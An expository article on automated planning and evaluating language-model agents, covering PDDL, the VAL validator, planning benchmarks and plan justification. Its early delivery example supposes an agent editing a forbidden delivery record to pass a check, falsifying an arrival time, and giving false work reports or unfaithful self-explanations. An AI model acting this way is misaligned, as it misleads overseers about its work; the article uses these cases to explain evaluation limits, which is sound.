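# Correct outcomes, valid plans and the reliability of agents' explanations of their own actions

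## Plans, reasoning traces, logs and explanations

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to choose actions in advance. A planner takes a starting situation, a goal and a list of available actions, and looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. For decades, planners were search programs that output only a list of steps. Large language models (LLMs) now do some of this work. They book travel, edit software and operate computers, and they also produce a lot of text describing their plans, their actions and the reasons for them.

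The easiest way to grade either kind of system is an outcome check, which tests only the final state or answer, such as whether a reservation exists. This leaves open what a correct outcome shows about the process, namely whether the steps were possible, needed and permitted and whether the reasoning behind them was sound. It also leaves open what an agent's own account of its work shows about the outcome or the process.

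### A delivery problem

A truck and a parcel are at A. The goal is to have the parcel at B. Open roads join A, B and a third place, C.

Planning researchers describe a problem like this with states and actions. A *state* is the set of facts that are true at one moment, here the position of the truck, the position of the parcel and the condition of the roads. Any fact outside the set counts as false. An *action* has *preconditions*, which must be true in a state for the action to be possible, and *effects*, the facts that it makes true or false. *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) introduced this format, and most planning languages still build on it. The actions below simplify a standard test problem called Logistics, as written out in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026). In that version, trucks can drive between any two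 places in the same city, but here the road must be open.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Load at X | Parcel at X, truck at X | Parcel in the truck, no longer at X |
| Drive from X to Y | Truck at X, open road from X to Y | Truck at Y, no longer at X |
| Unload at X | Parcel in the truck, truck at X | Parcel at X, no longer in the truck |

A *plan* is a sequence of actions meant to turn the starting state into one that satisfies the goal. The obvious plan here is to load, drive from A to B, and unload.

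| Moment | Truck | Parcel | Why the action was possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | At A | At A | |
| After "load" | At A | In the truck | Truck and parcel were both at A |
| After "drive A to B" | At B | In the truck | Truck was at A and the road was open |
| After "unload" | At B | At B | Parcel was in the truck and the truck was at B |

In the third row, the truck is at B with the parcel inside it, but the goal is still unmet because in this model a parcel in the truck is not *at* any place. With the roads fixed, the problem has twelve states (three positions for the truck times four for the parcel). Three of them satisfy the goal, since the truck may end up anywhere.

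In symbols, a transition function γ takes a state *s* and an action *a* to the next state, γ(*s*, *a*). If *s*₀ is the initial state, then *s*₁ = γ(*s*₀, load), *s*₂ = γ(*s*₁, drive A to B) and *s*₃ = γ(*s*₂, unload). The function is partial, meaning that γ(*s*, *a*) has no value if the preconditions of *a* fail in *s*. A plan is *executable* if γ has a value at every step, and *valid* if the last state also satisfies the goal.

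### How a language-model agent runs

A language-model agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, the model emits a structured request that names a tool and supplies the arguments, other software carries out the operation, and the result goes back to the model as text. This exchange repeats until the model stops requesting tools and writes a message to the user. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this loop as the core of OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

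Engineers call the surrounding software a harness or scaffold. For the delivery job, the harness would give the model a tool for each of the three actions, and probably a few for checking where the truck is and which roads are open. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues call the first kind *ontic* actions, which change the world, and the second kind *epistemic* actions, which only inspect it.

An agent can make the whole plan before its first tool call, or it can choose each action after seeing the result of the last one. In the second case there may never be a written plan, and the evaluator then treats the sequence of world-changing calls the agent made as the plan to judge.

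### Four records and their authors

A run can leave four records behind: a stated plan, a reasoning trace, a log and an account given afterwards.

The *stated plan* is the agent's written announcement of what it is going to do. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, distinguish two forms it takes in coding work: ordinary prose ("I'll load the parcel, then drive to B") and entries in a structured task list. Codex has a built-in tool for such lists. The agent may drop a stated plan at the first obstacle.

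The *reasoning trace*, also called the chain of thought, is the text that a model writes before its answer or action. The programmer Armin Ronacher points out that it is plain text, which the model has learned to put in a scratchpad. In an agent, it can also appear between tool calls.

The model writes the trace, but outsiders may not see the original text. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, the company returns a summary written by a different model. No setting returns the original, and many of the models return no reasoning text at all unless the developer asks for it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement, in which the company withholds the raw text but provides a summary on request. A false statement in a visible trace could therefore be the agent's mistake or the summariser's, and a customer has no direct way to tell which.

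The *log* is the record of executed actions. The harness adds an entry as each call goes through, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich stress that the agent does not write the log. Some designs protect this separation further. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a system in which the harness writes events to an append-only log, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. The log sits outside both the harness and the sandbox, the closed-off environment in which the model's code runs.

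A log still has limits. It records requests and results but not reasons, and an entry showing that "unload at B" succeeded is only as reliable as the unloading tool's reply. If that tool is faulty, the parcel may still be in the truck. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes a related distinction between the *transcript*, the complete record of a run, and the *outcome*, the final state of the environment. An agent may write at the end of the transcript that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A transcript in this sense is broader than a log because it includes the model's own prose as well as the harness's entries, so anyone who wants to check the prose against the entries has to separate them first.

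Finally, the agent gives an account afterwards, which can contain both a work report and a self-explanation. A *work report* is the agent's account of what it did and what resulted. A *self-explanation* is its account of why it acted as it did. Every turn in Codex ends with a message to the user, and Bolin's example, "I added the architecture.md you asked for", is a work report. Many users read mainly this message. The agent may include a self-explanation in the same message or give one only later, when somebody asks.

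If the explanation comes later, the model writes it as new text from whatever the harness supplies at that point, which may not include the original reasoning. In OpenAI's example of a multi-step conversation, the system carries the inputs and outputs forward and discards the reasoning in between. Anthropic instead has developers send an encrypted copy of the full reasoning back with the conversation. When a conversation nears the limit of how much text the model can take in, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, and the model answers later questions from that. Even when the model has the full history, its answer to "why did you take that road?" is new text rather than a readout of the process that chose the road.

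### How a delivery can be right or wrong

In each of the next four runs, an outcome check passes.

The first plan is load, drive A to B, unload, unload. The parcel reaches B at the third step and stays there, but the fourth action is impossible because the truck is already empty. Under the formal definition, the plan is not valid because γ has no value for unloading an empty truck, so the sequence has no final state. Working software still has to handle the request, and designs differ. A simulator can let the impossible action do nothing, which hides the mistake from anyone who looks only at the end. A tool can return an error message and let the agent carry on. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues end the run immediately, arguing that in a deployed system such an action would be "unsafe, illegal or physically impossible". Their environment does let the run continue after rejecting a garbled request,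 such as one that names a parcel that doesn't exist. Ending the run seems excessive for an empty truck, but less so in another of their test problems, where the actions put patients into hospital beds and one precondition is that the bed is free.

The truck could also go through C: load, drive A to C, drive C to B, unload. Every action is possible when its turn comes and the parcel arrives, so the plan is valid, but it is one action longer than necessary. Deleting only the drive to C breaks the plan, because the next action requires the truck to be at C. The two drives are wasteful only as a pair, compared with the direct road. A trip to C added after the delivery is easier to identify as waste, because an evaluator can delete that one action and everything before it still works.

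An action can meet all its preconditions and still be forbidden. Suppose the depot keeps a delivery record, the evaluator checks this record instead of the parcel, and the depot forbids the agent to edit it. If the agent nonetheless has write access, it can change the entry to "at B" and pass the check while the parcel is still at A. It can also deliver the parcel late and then alter the arrival time, in which case it reaches the goal but still breaks the rule. A formal model that contains only load, drive and unload doesn't help in either case, because it has no action for editing the record. Someone has to think of the rule and write it down beforehand, or notice the edit when reading the log afterwards.

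In the remaining case, the agent gives false reasoning for a plan with no visible faults. The agent loads the parcel, drives straight from A to B and unloads. This plan is valid, as short as possible and within the rules. But the agent wrote in its reasoning trace that the truck must take the direct road because the road through C is closed, when that road is actually open.

The agent's mistaken belief that the road through C is closed made no difference to this parcel. But if roadworks close the direct road the next day, an agent that still holds this belief will declare the delivery impossible, even though the route through C is available. An evaluator who had checked only where the first parcel ended up would have had no warning of this. The other three runs carry similar risks, in different ways, because behaviour that led to the correct outcome once may fail or do damage when circumstances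 change.

The agent's account can be wrong too, whether or not the plan is good. For example, the agent might report, "I checked the roads, loaded the parcel and drove to B", when the log has no entry for checking the roads. Comparing the account with the log reveals this false work report.

A false self-explanation is harder to catch. Suppose the agent loads, drives directly to B, unloads, and explains that it took the direct road because that road is the shortest. Suppose also that the agent actually takes whichever route its instructions list first, and the direct road happened to be first. Then the plan is good, the direct road is the shortest, and the report of what the agent did is accurate, but the stated reason for choosing the road is false. Nobody could detect this from the log, since an agent that did compare distances would have left the same entries. To find out, someone would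 have to list the route through C first and see which way the truck goes.

The agent that thought the road through C was closed might say afterwards that it drove directly for that reason. If that belief did cause its choice, its explanation is false about the road but true about the agent. The explanation about the shortest road is accurate about the road but misstates why the agent chose it. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* when it names the factors that produced the behaviour. By that standard, the agent with the mistaken belief gave the better explanation, although anyone with a map would find the other one more convincing.

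## Valid plans and how planning benchmarks check them

To reject the delivery plan with the extra unload, an evaluator needs an exact definition of a valid plan and a program that checks plans against it. Planning researchers had both long before language models were used to generate plans.

### Planning tasks

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues write a *planning task* as Π = ⟨*S*, *A*, γ, *s*₀, *G*⟩. *S* is the set of possible states, *A* is the set of actions and *G* is the set of states that satisfy the goal. As before, γ is the transition function and *s*₀ is the initial state. In the delivery problem, *A* contains twelve actions: three loads, three unloads and six drives.

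The preconditions and effects fix γ completely. Write pre(*a*) for the facts that action *a* requires, add(*a*) for the facts it makes true and del(*a*) for the facts it makes false. If the state *s* contains every fact in pre(*a*), then

γ(*s*, *a*) = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

In words, take the old state, strike out what stops being true and put in what becomes true.

A plan is valid if γ has a value at every step and the last state belongs to *G*. A task Π is *solvable* if it has a valid plan, and *L*\*(Π) is the length of the shortest one. For the delivery, *L*\* is 3.

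A plan can fail because it contains an impossible action or because it ends outside *G*. The plan "load, drive A to B, unload, load" fails for the second reason. Only the final state counts, and although the parcel is at B after three steps, the fourth puts it back in the truck.

Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, use these words differently. They call a plan "valid" if it breaks no rule (executable, in the terms used here) and "successful" if it also reaches the goal (valid, in the terms used here). On their puzzle about crossing a small grid with walls, the model DeepSeek V3, given only the instructions, produced 16% "valid" plans and no "successful" ones.

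### PDDL

Researchers write planning tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL, which Drew McDermott and colleagues introduced in 1998. A task comes in two files. The *domain file* describes the types of object, the facts that can hold and the actions. The *task file* lists the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. The same domain file can be used for any number of tasks, such as deliveries with different maps and parcels.

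In a domain file for the delivery problem, the drive action would look like this:

```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?t - truck ?x ?y - place)
  :precondition (and (at ?t ?x) (open-road ?x ?y))
  :effect (and (at ?t ?y) (not (at ?t ?x))))
```

The names that begin with a question mark are variables. Substituting real places for them yields all six drives, so nobody has to write those out one by one. The task file would contain these lines:

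```
(:objects truck1 - truck parcel1 - parcel a b c - place)
(:init (at truck1 a) (at parcel1 a)
       (open-road a b) (open-road b a) (open-road a c)
       (open-road c a) (open-road b c) (open-road c b))
(:goal (at parcel1 b))
```

Later versions of PDDL support numbers, which Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues use to limit the capacity of the computer servers in one of their domains.

### A validator at work

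A *validator* reads the two files and a plan, simulates the plan and accepts or rejects it. The standard validator is VAL, which Richard Howey, Derek Long and Maria Fox developed in the early 2000s. The International Planning Competition, a recurring contest between planning programs, adopted it for its own checks. A validator checks the plan "load, drive A to B, unload, unload" in the following steps.

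| Step | Action | Facts the action requires | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Load at A | Parcel at A, truck at A | Both hold; the parcel is now in the truck |
| 2 | Drive A to B | Truck at A, open road from A to B | Both hold; the truck is now at B |
| 3 | Unload at B | Parcel in the truck, truck at B | Both hold; the parcel is now at B |
| 4 | Unload at B | Parcel in the truck, truck at B | The parcel is not in the truck, so reject |

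An outcome check would pass this plan, since the parcel is at B when the simulation stops. VAL rejects it and reports the step that failed and its unmet precondition. Removing the fourth action gives a valid plan.

Because a rejection doesn't show how bad a plan was, Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025), in *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*, measure the share of a plan that runs before the first violation. That share is three quarters for the plan above, and the language models they tested seldom reached it. In 58.3% of the invalid plans, the first action broke a rule. The average plan had 3.55 executable actions, while the optimal plans for the same problems averaged 9.47 actions.

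Checking a plan is much easier than finding one. A validator goes through the plan once, so a thousand-step plan takes a thousand checks. A planner may have to search through an enormous number of sequences before it finds one that works. This makes validators useful for evaluating language models, because they can grade a plan without any information about how the model produced it.

### PlanBench and its renamed domains

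*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, 2023) used VAL to grade language models on standard planning domains. Its main domain was Blocksworld, in which a hand rearranges stacks of blocks. The hand moves one block at a time and can take a block only if nothing is on top of it. PlanBench describes each problem in English, translates the model's answer back into PDDL actions and passes the result to VAL. GPT-4 found a valid plan for 206 of 600 problems (34.3%), and the older InstructGPT-3 found one for 41.

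Many of GPT-4's plans still missed the goal when Valmeekam and colleagues regraded them under more forgiving rules, in which every action was always possible and no action made any fact false. Those failures were therefore not just small slips over preconditions.

A valid plan can include unnecessary actions, as one of GPT-4's correct answers shows. The yellow block was on the orange one, the red block was on the blue one, and the goal was to have orange on red. Four actions are enough: unstack yellow, put it down, pick up orange, and stack it on red. GPT-4 used six, because it also took red off blue and put it on the table. VAL accepts this plan, since each action is possible and orange ends up on red. In a different PlanBench test, which required the fastest plan, GPT-4 gave the same six actions and failed.

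The benchmark also contains disguised, or "obfuscated", domains. In Mystery Blocksworld, picking up a block is "attack", putting it down is "succumb", and a block that sits on another one "craves" it. The rules are the same, so the change doesn't affect a classical planner. GPT-4's score fell to 26 out of 600 (4.3%) with these misleading words and to 12 (2%) with random strings. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that its earlier successes had owed more to pattern matching than to reasoning. That conclusion was reasonable for GPT-4, but it became a common view of language models in general, and later results have undermined that broader view.

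### Language models against classical planners

The strongest evidence for the change comes from *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) by Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, who have since extended the work to models from 2026. They generated 45 new tasks for each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition, so that no model could have seen the answers in training. The tasks are far larger than PlanBench's. The Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench, and some plans have more than a thousand steps. Each model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, and a task counted as solved only if VAL accepted the plan.

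Three classical planners attempted the same tasks, with 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory for each. Scorpion Maidu and DecStar had won tracks of the 2023 competition, and LAMA is a common baseline. The language models then attempted the tasks again with every name in every file replaced by a random string. The classical planners' results apply unchanged to the renamed tasks.

| System | Solved with original names (of 360) | Solved with scrambled names |
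|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

A lead of eleven tasks out of 360, with one attempt at each, is too small to settle whether Gemini 3.1 Pro or Scorpion Maidu is the better planner. The totals also depend on the choice of domains. In Childsnack, which involves making sandwiches for children with allergies, Gemini solved 44 of 45 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 23. In Rovers, which involves coordinating vehicles on another planet, Gemini solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Corrêa and colleagues note that the models do especially well where a plan repeats the same pattern of actions. The table does establish that the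 two planners performed roughly equally on a hard test, only a few years after GPT-3.5 solved nothing.

The totals are on par, but classical planners run on one processor core and often finish within seconds, while the language models need clusters of specialised chips. A language model's plan also isn't guaranteed to be valid, so without VAL a user would have to work out which of Gemini's answers were the 245 valid ones.

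Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, tested harder Blocksworld problems, again using VAL to check the plans. In one series, Gemini 3 Pro had to dig target blocks out of many towers and stack them. It produced valid plans of the minimum length for some problems with more than 100 target blocks, whereas LAMA began to fail or produce longer plans than necessary at around 25. Gemini sometimes failed one problem but solved a larger one, so its success on one problem poorly predicted its success on the next.

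Less familiar kinds of problem remain harder. *MindTopo* (2026) tests whether models can recognise topological relations and act on them. GPT-6 Astra had the best average of the models on the planning tasks, at 49.8%. On the easy planning tasks, it scored 81.9%, compared with 99.9% for people.

### What scrambled names can show

Renaming leaves γ unchanged. Every plan for the original task corresponds to exactly one plan for the scrambled task, with the same length and the same intermediate states. If a model solves fewer tasks after the change, the names must have been helping it. DeepSeek-R1 lost 41% of its successes and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 6%, so by this test DeepSeek-R1 relied on the names much more.

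Meaningless names also make a problem harder to read and an answer harder to write, so a drop in success does not show that the model was only matching patterns before. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, tested Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model, on the same 40 Blocksworld tasks with increasing amounts of renaming. Its success rate fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40% with everything renamed. The model attempted every task, and the extra failures were impossible or malformed actions. A malformed action may be only an error in copying a random string. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer reasoning traces for the renamed tasks and sometimes hit the limit of 65,536 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), which may explain part of its small drop in success.

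A high score on scrambled tasks also does not show that the model worked everything out from the rules. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning traces and found that it often recognised the domain despite the scrambled names. For example, a grid with things to push is probably Sokoban, a well-known puzzle game, even if the boxes have been renamed. The model consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. In the four domains it recognised, it could have used strategies from its training.

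The model's total fell by seven tasks both in the domains it recognised, from 104 to 97, and in the others, from 141 to 134. If such recall were the main reason for the high score, the total should have fallen less in the recognised domains. The comparison is rough, because the domains differ in other ways and a model can be familiar with a domain without mentioning it in the trace. Still, it supports Corrêa and colleagues' view that recall doesn't explain the whole result.

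Bohnet and colleagues disguised Blocksworld more deeply by changing its form as well as its vocabulary. They rewrote it as an abstract graph, a network of points and links, in which the table becomes a central point and each tower a branch. Nothing in the new version suggests stacking. Gemini 3 Pro still found optimal plans, but it started to fail earlier, at around 90 target blocks, and failed consistently beyond 150.

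Changing the structure of the task can show more about how a model plans. In the basic series, each tower hid at most one target block, so a simple routine of clearing the block, moving it and going on to the next was enough. Bohnet and colleagues then put two targets in each tower, which makes this routine inefficient. Gemini's success rate stayed at about 58%, but its valid plans were now 25% to 35% longer than necessary. The researchers infer that the model had a good strategy for the simple case and used a cruder one when that strategy no longer fitted. VAL accepted the longer plans, so the success rate alone would not have shown the difference.

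### Planning first and acting step by step

In all these tests, the model writes one complete plan and stops, whereas an agent can act, look at the result and act again. In October 2026, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compared the two approaches on 50 tasks they wrote in five domains: Blocksworld, Logistics, a robot with two grippers, assigning traffic to servers and placing patients in hospital beds. The shortest plans for these tasks ranged from 2 to 63 actions. The systems saw only an English description of each task, while VAL checked every action against the task's hidden PDDL model.

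In the *offline* condition, the system had to return a whole plan or declare the task unsolvable. In the *online* condition, it used some tools to inspect the state and others to change it. One impossible action ended the run, as in the empty-truck example.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which are not trained to reason at length before answering. They wanted to know whether the techniques engineers add around a model supply the planning ability people credit them with, and a reasoning model already does some of what those techniques do. Offline, they tried six prompting strategies, from a direct request to *Tree of Thoughts*, in which the model proposes several continuations, scores them and keeps the best. Online, they tried three agent designs. *ReAct* alternates a reasoning step with one tool call, *Reflexion* adds a memory of lessons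 from rejected calls, and *Critic* has the same model review each proposed action. They did 1,800 runs, 1,200 offline and 600 online.

| Model | Best offline result (40 solvable tasks) | Best online result (the same tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65.0% | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 12.5% |

These scores are consistent with those of Corrêa and colleagues. GPT-4o is an older model than GPT-4.1, which solved only 20 of the 360 competition tasks, and the tasks in this study are much smaller. The scores are therefore weak evidence of what the best models of late 2026 can do. The study is more useful for its account of how plans fail and its comparison of planning with acting.

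Depending on the strategy, between 46% and 64% of the offline plans for solvable tasks contained an illegal action, and such plans made up 89% of all failures. Far fewer plans, 2.5% to 9%, contained only legal actions but did not reach the goal. One exception was Flash-Lite when asked directly, which gave executable plans for 45% of the tasks, but only 25% of its plans reached the goal.

The online condition can't be harder than the offline one in principle, and it might be easier, since the agent can look before it acts. An agent can spend four calls reading the task, privately work out a full plan as an offline system would, carry it out one action at a time and then submit. For the longest task, with 63 actions, this takes 68 of the agent's 189 calls. A model can therefore achieve online any success it achieves offline.

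Every model nevertheless did worse online. Part of the gap in the table arises because it compares the best of six strategies with the best of three designs, but a gap remains between the simplest version of each. GPT-4o solved 57.5% with a direct request and 40% with ReAct. The agents checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, although the instructions advised them to check when unsure. Illegal actions ended about two thirds of the runs on solvable tasks. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suspect that the agents are overconfident, committing to one action after another without a complete plan and on beliefs they rarely test. They acknowledge that ending a run after one illegal action also worsens the results. A system that returned an error message instead would let the agents try again.

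The techniques made less difference than the choice of model. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step raised its score by 20 points. That gain may well be real, but with only 40 tasks and so many comparisons, a difference had to reach 25 points to be statistically significant. The evidence for the methods that use more compute is weaker. Tree of Thoughts used about 22 times as many tokens as a direct request and lowered the score of three of the four models. Critic left the rate of illegal actions almost unchanged. Its reviewer saw only the same history as the agent and could not inspect the state. The paper recommends putting a real validator between the agent and its tools to stop illegal actions before they take effect. Whether the agent would then recover is an open question.

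### Tasks that have no valid plan

Ten of the 50 tasks were unsolvable. A validator can't establish this, because rejecting one plan doesn't show that every other plan would fail. Someone has to prove that no valid plan exists, for example by listing every state that the actions can reach. Suppose that both roads into B are closed. The truck can then be at A or C, and the parcel can be at A, at C or in the truck. None of these six reachable states is in *G*, so no plan can deliver the parcel.

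Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues made their unsolvable tasks by slightly changing solvable ones, such as by removing the only truck in the destination city or asking for a tower of blocks that closes in a circle. The systems declared such a task unsolvable in 32 of 360 runs, or 8.9%. Even this rate overstates how well they recognized such tasks, because 13 of the 22 offline successes came from a single task in which the robot could never pick anything up. In 1,440 runs on solvable tasks, the systems claimed only once that no plan existed. They tried to produce a plan almost regardless of whether one existed. In the online runs, about nine in ten of the unsolvable tasks they failed to recognize ended with an illegal action.

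Models that score better on solvable tasks may still fail to recognise unsolvable ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, recognised 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld problems in a 2024 test that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues cite. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed open models on the eight kinds of question in a benchmark called ACPBench Hard. Larger models and longer reasoning improved answers about whether an action is possible and what it changes, but did little for answers about whether a given state can be reached at all, which a model must judge to see that a goal is impossible. The largest of these models had 27 billion parameters, against 671 billion for DeepSeek-R1, so the pattern may not extend to frontier systems. Corrêa and colleagues' results can't settle the question, because a system scored in their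 test only by producing a valid plan.

### Benchmarks in plain language

Few tasks that people give agents come with a PDDL model, so benchmarks closer to everyday requests need another way to grade plans.

TravelPlanner is a benchmark for generating travel itineraries. Armony and colleagues describe it as reporting the share of constraints, typically ones such as a budget, that a plan satisfies. This kind of check can give partial credit, and it accepts any itinerary that meets the requirements. A step that nobody anticipated therefore passes unless a listed constraint forbids it, whereas a PDDL validator rejects any action that the domain file doesn't provide for.

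Researchers at Google published the Natural Plan benchmark in 2024. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) reports that it has 1,000 problems about finding a time in several people's calendars, 1,000 about meeting friends across a city and 1,600 about trips through several cities. According to *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026), the original protocol counts an answer as correct only if it exactly matches a reference answer. In the delivery problem, the valid route through C would be marked wrong if the reference were the direct route.

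An exact match is a fair test only if each problem has one right answer and the reference is that answer. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, inspected Natural Plan by hand after noticing that some models did well on calendar problems and very badly on trip problems. Some of the calendar problems had several suitable times but only one labelled answer. In the trip problems, the reference counts a day of travel as a day in both cities, whereas GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted it only for the city of departure. For example, a traveller who wants three days in Rome and four in Paris needs six days by the reference's count, because the flight day counts twice, but seven by the models' count, which makes a six-day trip look impossible.

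The effect on scores can be large. On the trip problems, La Malfa and colleagues measured 98.4% for Gemini 3 Flash and 5.3% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 scored 82.9% on calendars and 85.3% on meetings, so its low trip score is more likely due to a different reading of the travel day than to an inability to plan trips. However, they documented that reading only for the two earlier GPT models.

La Malfa and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5-mini, to check whether each answer agreed with the reference, rather than requiring an exact match. This allows for differences in wording but adds grading error. When they graded the same answers three times, one score varied by 12 points. They graded PlanBench the same way, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 97% on Mystery Blocksworld, where GPT-4 had earlier scored 4.3%. The improvement is surely real, but the two percentages do not measure quite the same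 thing, because VAL, not a language model, checked GPT-4's plans.

### What a valid plan leaves open

VAL checks only the plan, not how a system produced it. If one system finds "load, drive A to B, unload" by searching all twelve states, another copies it from a worked example and a third guesses it, VAL returns the same verdict for all three. That verdict applies only to this task and doesn't show what a system would do if the direct road were closed.

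The verdict also depends on the PDDL model, which can be wrong, sometimes because it is too narrow. *EvoPlan* (2026) describes an experiment with household tasks in which the goals and the actions used different words, such as "hot" and "heated". Fast Downward, a widely used classical planner, solved all 59 tasks whose goal terms appeared in the action model and none of the other 75. Any person would have seen that the words meant the same, but the planner was right by the formal definition, because no action in the file could make those goals true.

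This matters more now that language models write PDDL from a user's description. A file can be syntactically correct and solvable yet describe the wrong problem. *PDDLCoder* (2026) therefore runs the plans from generated files in a separate, trusted environment, which few users have.

A model that is too permissive does more harm than one that is too narrow, because it leads to plans that only look safe. The standard Logistics domain, for example, has no facts about roads, so VAL would accept "load, drive A to B, unload" even if roadworks had closed the road from A to B.

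## Plans in which every action is needed

A validator accepts the plan that makes the delivery by way of C, and it would also accept a plan in which the truck first made an unnecessary trip to C and back. Planning researchers have a stricter standard that requires every action to contribute to the goal. This standard is the oldest precise version of the idea that a plan can be right for the right reasons.

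### Causal links

A *causal link* joins two actions when the first supplies a fact that the second needs. Noor and Siddiqui (2026), in *Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution*, write it as an arrow from the first action to the second, labelled with the fact. Planners that work with links usually add two dummy actions, "start", which supplies every fact in the initial state, and "finish", which needs every fact in the goal. With these included, the plan "load, drive A to B, unload" has seven links.

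| Supplier | Fact | Action that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Parcel at A | Load |
| Start | Truck at A | Load |
| Start | Truck at A | Drive A to B |
| Start | Open road from A to B | Drive A to B |
| Load | Parcel in the truck | Unload |
| Drive A to B | Truck at B | Unload |
| Unload | Parcel at B | Finish |

No link runs from "load" to "drive", because a truck can drive empty. Loading still has to come first, because "load" needs "truck at A" to be true and driving away makes it false. An action is a *threat* to a link if it could come between the supplier and the user and delete the fact. Noor and Siddiqui explain that a plan is valid exactly when every precondition has a link that nothing threatens. The links therefore prove that the plan works and record what each action is for.

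### Kinds of justification

Fink and Yang (1993), in *A Spectrum of Plan Justifications*, used this idea to define several strengths of "every action is needed".

Their weakest version, *backward justification*, starts at the goal and works back. An action passes if it is the last one to supply a fact needed by the goal or by another action that passes. In "load, drive A to B, unload, drive B to C", the final drive fails because neither the goal nor any other action needs its result. The test is quick but misses some unnecessary actions. Suppose you want a cup of hot water and have a kettle of it, and you plan to pour the water into the cup and then microwave it. Microwaving passes because it is the last action to make the water hot, even though the water was already hot.

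A stricter test is to delete the action and check whether the remaining plan is still valid. An action is *justified* if the plan is invalid without it (Fink and Yang's term is "well-justified"). The microwave step is not justified, because the plan is still valid without it.

Whether an action is needed can depend on what else is in the plan. Suppose the kettle starts out cold and the plan is to boil the water, pour it and microwave the cup. Deleting either heating step still leaves hot water, so neither step is justified, but deleting both leaves a cup of cold water. Anyone removing unneeded actions this way has to delete them one at a time and test the plan again after each deletion.

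Testing actions one at a time also misses groups of actions that can be removed together but not individually. Here is the effect of various deletions on the plan "load, drive A to C, drive C to A, drive A to B, unload".

| Deleted | Result |
|---|---|
| Load | The parcel is not in the truck, so unloading is impossible |
| Drive A to C | The truck is still at A, so "drive C to A" is impossible |
| Drive C to A | The truck is still at C, so "drive A to B" is impossible |
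| Drive A to B | The truck is still at A, so unloading at B is impossible |
| Unload | Every action is possible, but the parcel stays in the truck |
| Drive A to C and drive C to A | The plan is valid |

Every action in this plan is justified, even though two of the five are useless. GPT-4's six-action PlanBench answer contains another such pair, the two needless moves of the red block. Neither can be removed alone, because without the first the hand has no red block to put down, and without the second it is still holding the red block and can't pick up the orange one.

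Fink and Yang call a plan *perfectly justified* if deleting any one or more of its actions would make it invalid. A shortest plan is always perfectly justified, because otherwise deleting actions would produce a shorter valid plan. A perfectly justified plan is not always a shortest one, however. The delivery by way of C is perfectly justified, but the direct route is shorter.

Getting from one route to the other requires replacing actions as well as deleting them, which Noor and Siddiqui's method does. In their example, a nine-action plan uses a single lift to carry one passenger up a floor and then go down two floors to fetch another. If a second lift is already waiting beside the second passenger, three actions with that lift can replace four with the first. The first lift's remaining trip down, which was justified in the original plan, then has no purpose, and deleting it leaves seven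 actions.

### Finding the useless actions

A plan with 30 actions has more than a billion subsets, any of which might be removable. Testing one subset is easy, because a validator only has to run the shortened plan. But Fink and Yang state that removing all the useless actions is *NP-complete*. No known method solves problems of this kind quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

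They therefore offer a greedy algorithm, which gets close to perfect justification at a reasonable cost:

1. Delete one action.
2. Delete every later action that has become impossible as a result, and repeat until all the remaining actions are possible.
3. If the shortened plan still reaches the goal, keep it. Otherwise, restore the deleted actions and try another one.

On the detour plan, the algorithm deletes "drive A to C", finds that "drive C to A" is now impossible, and deletes that too, leaving the three-action delivery. For an ordinary step-by-step plan, the running time grows with the square of the number of actions multiplied by the total number of preconditions and effects. Later researchers call such procedures *action elimination*.

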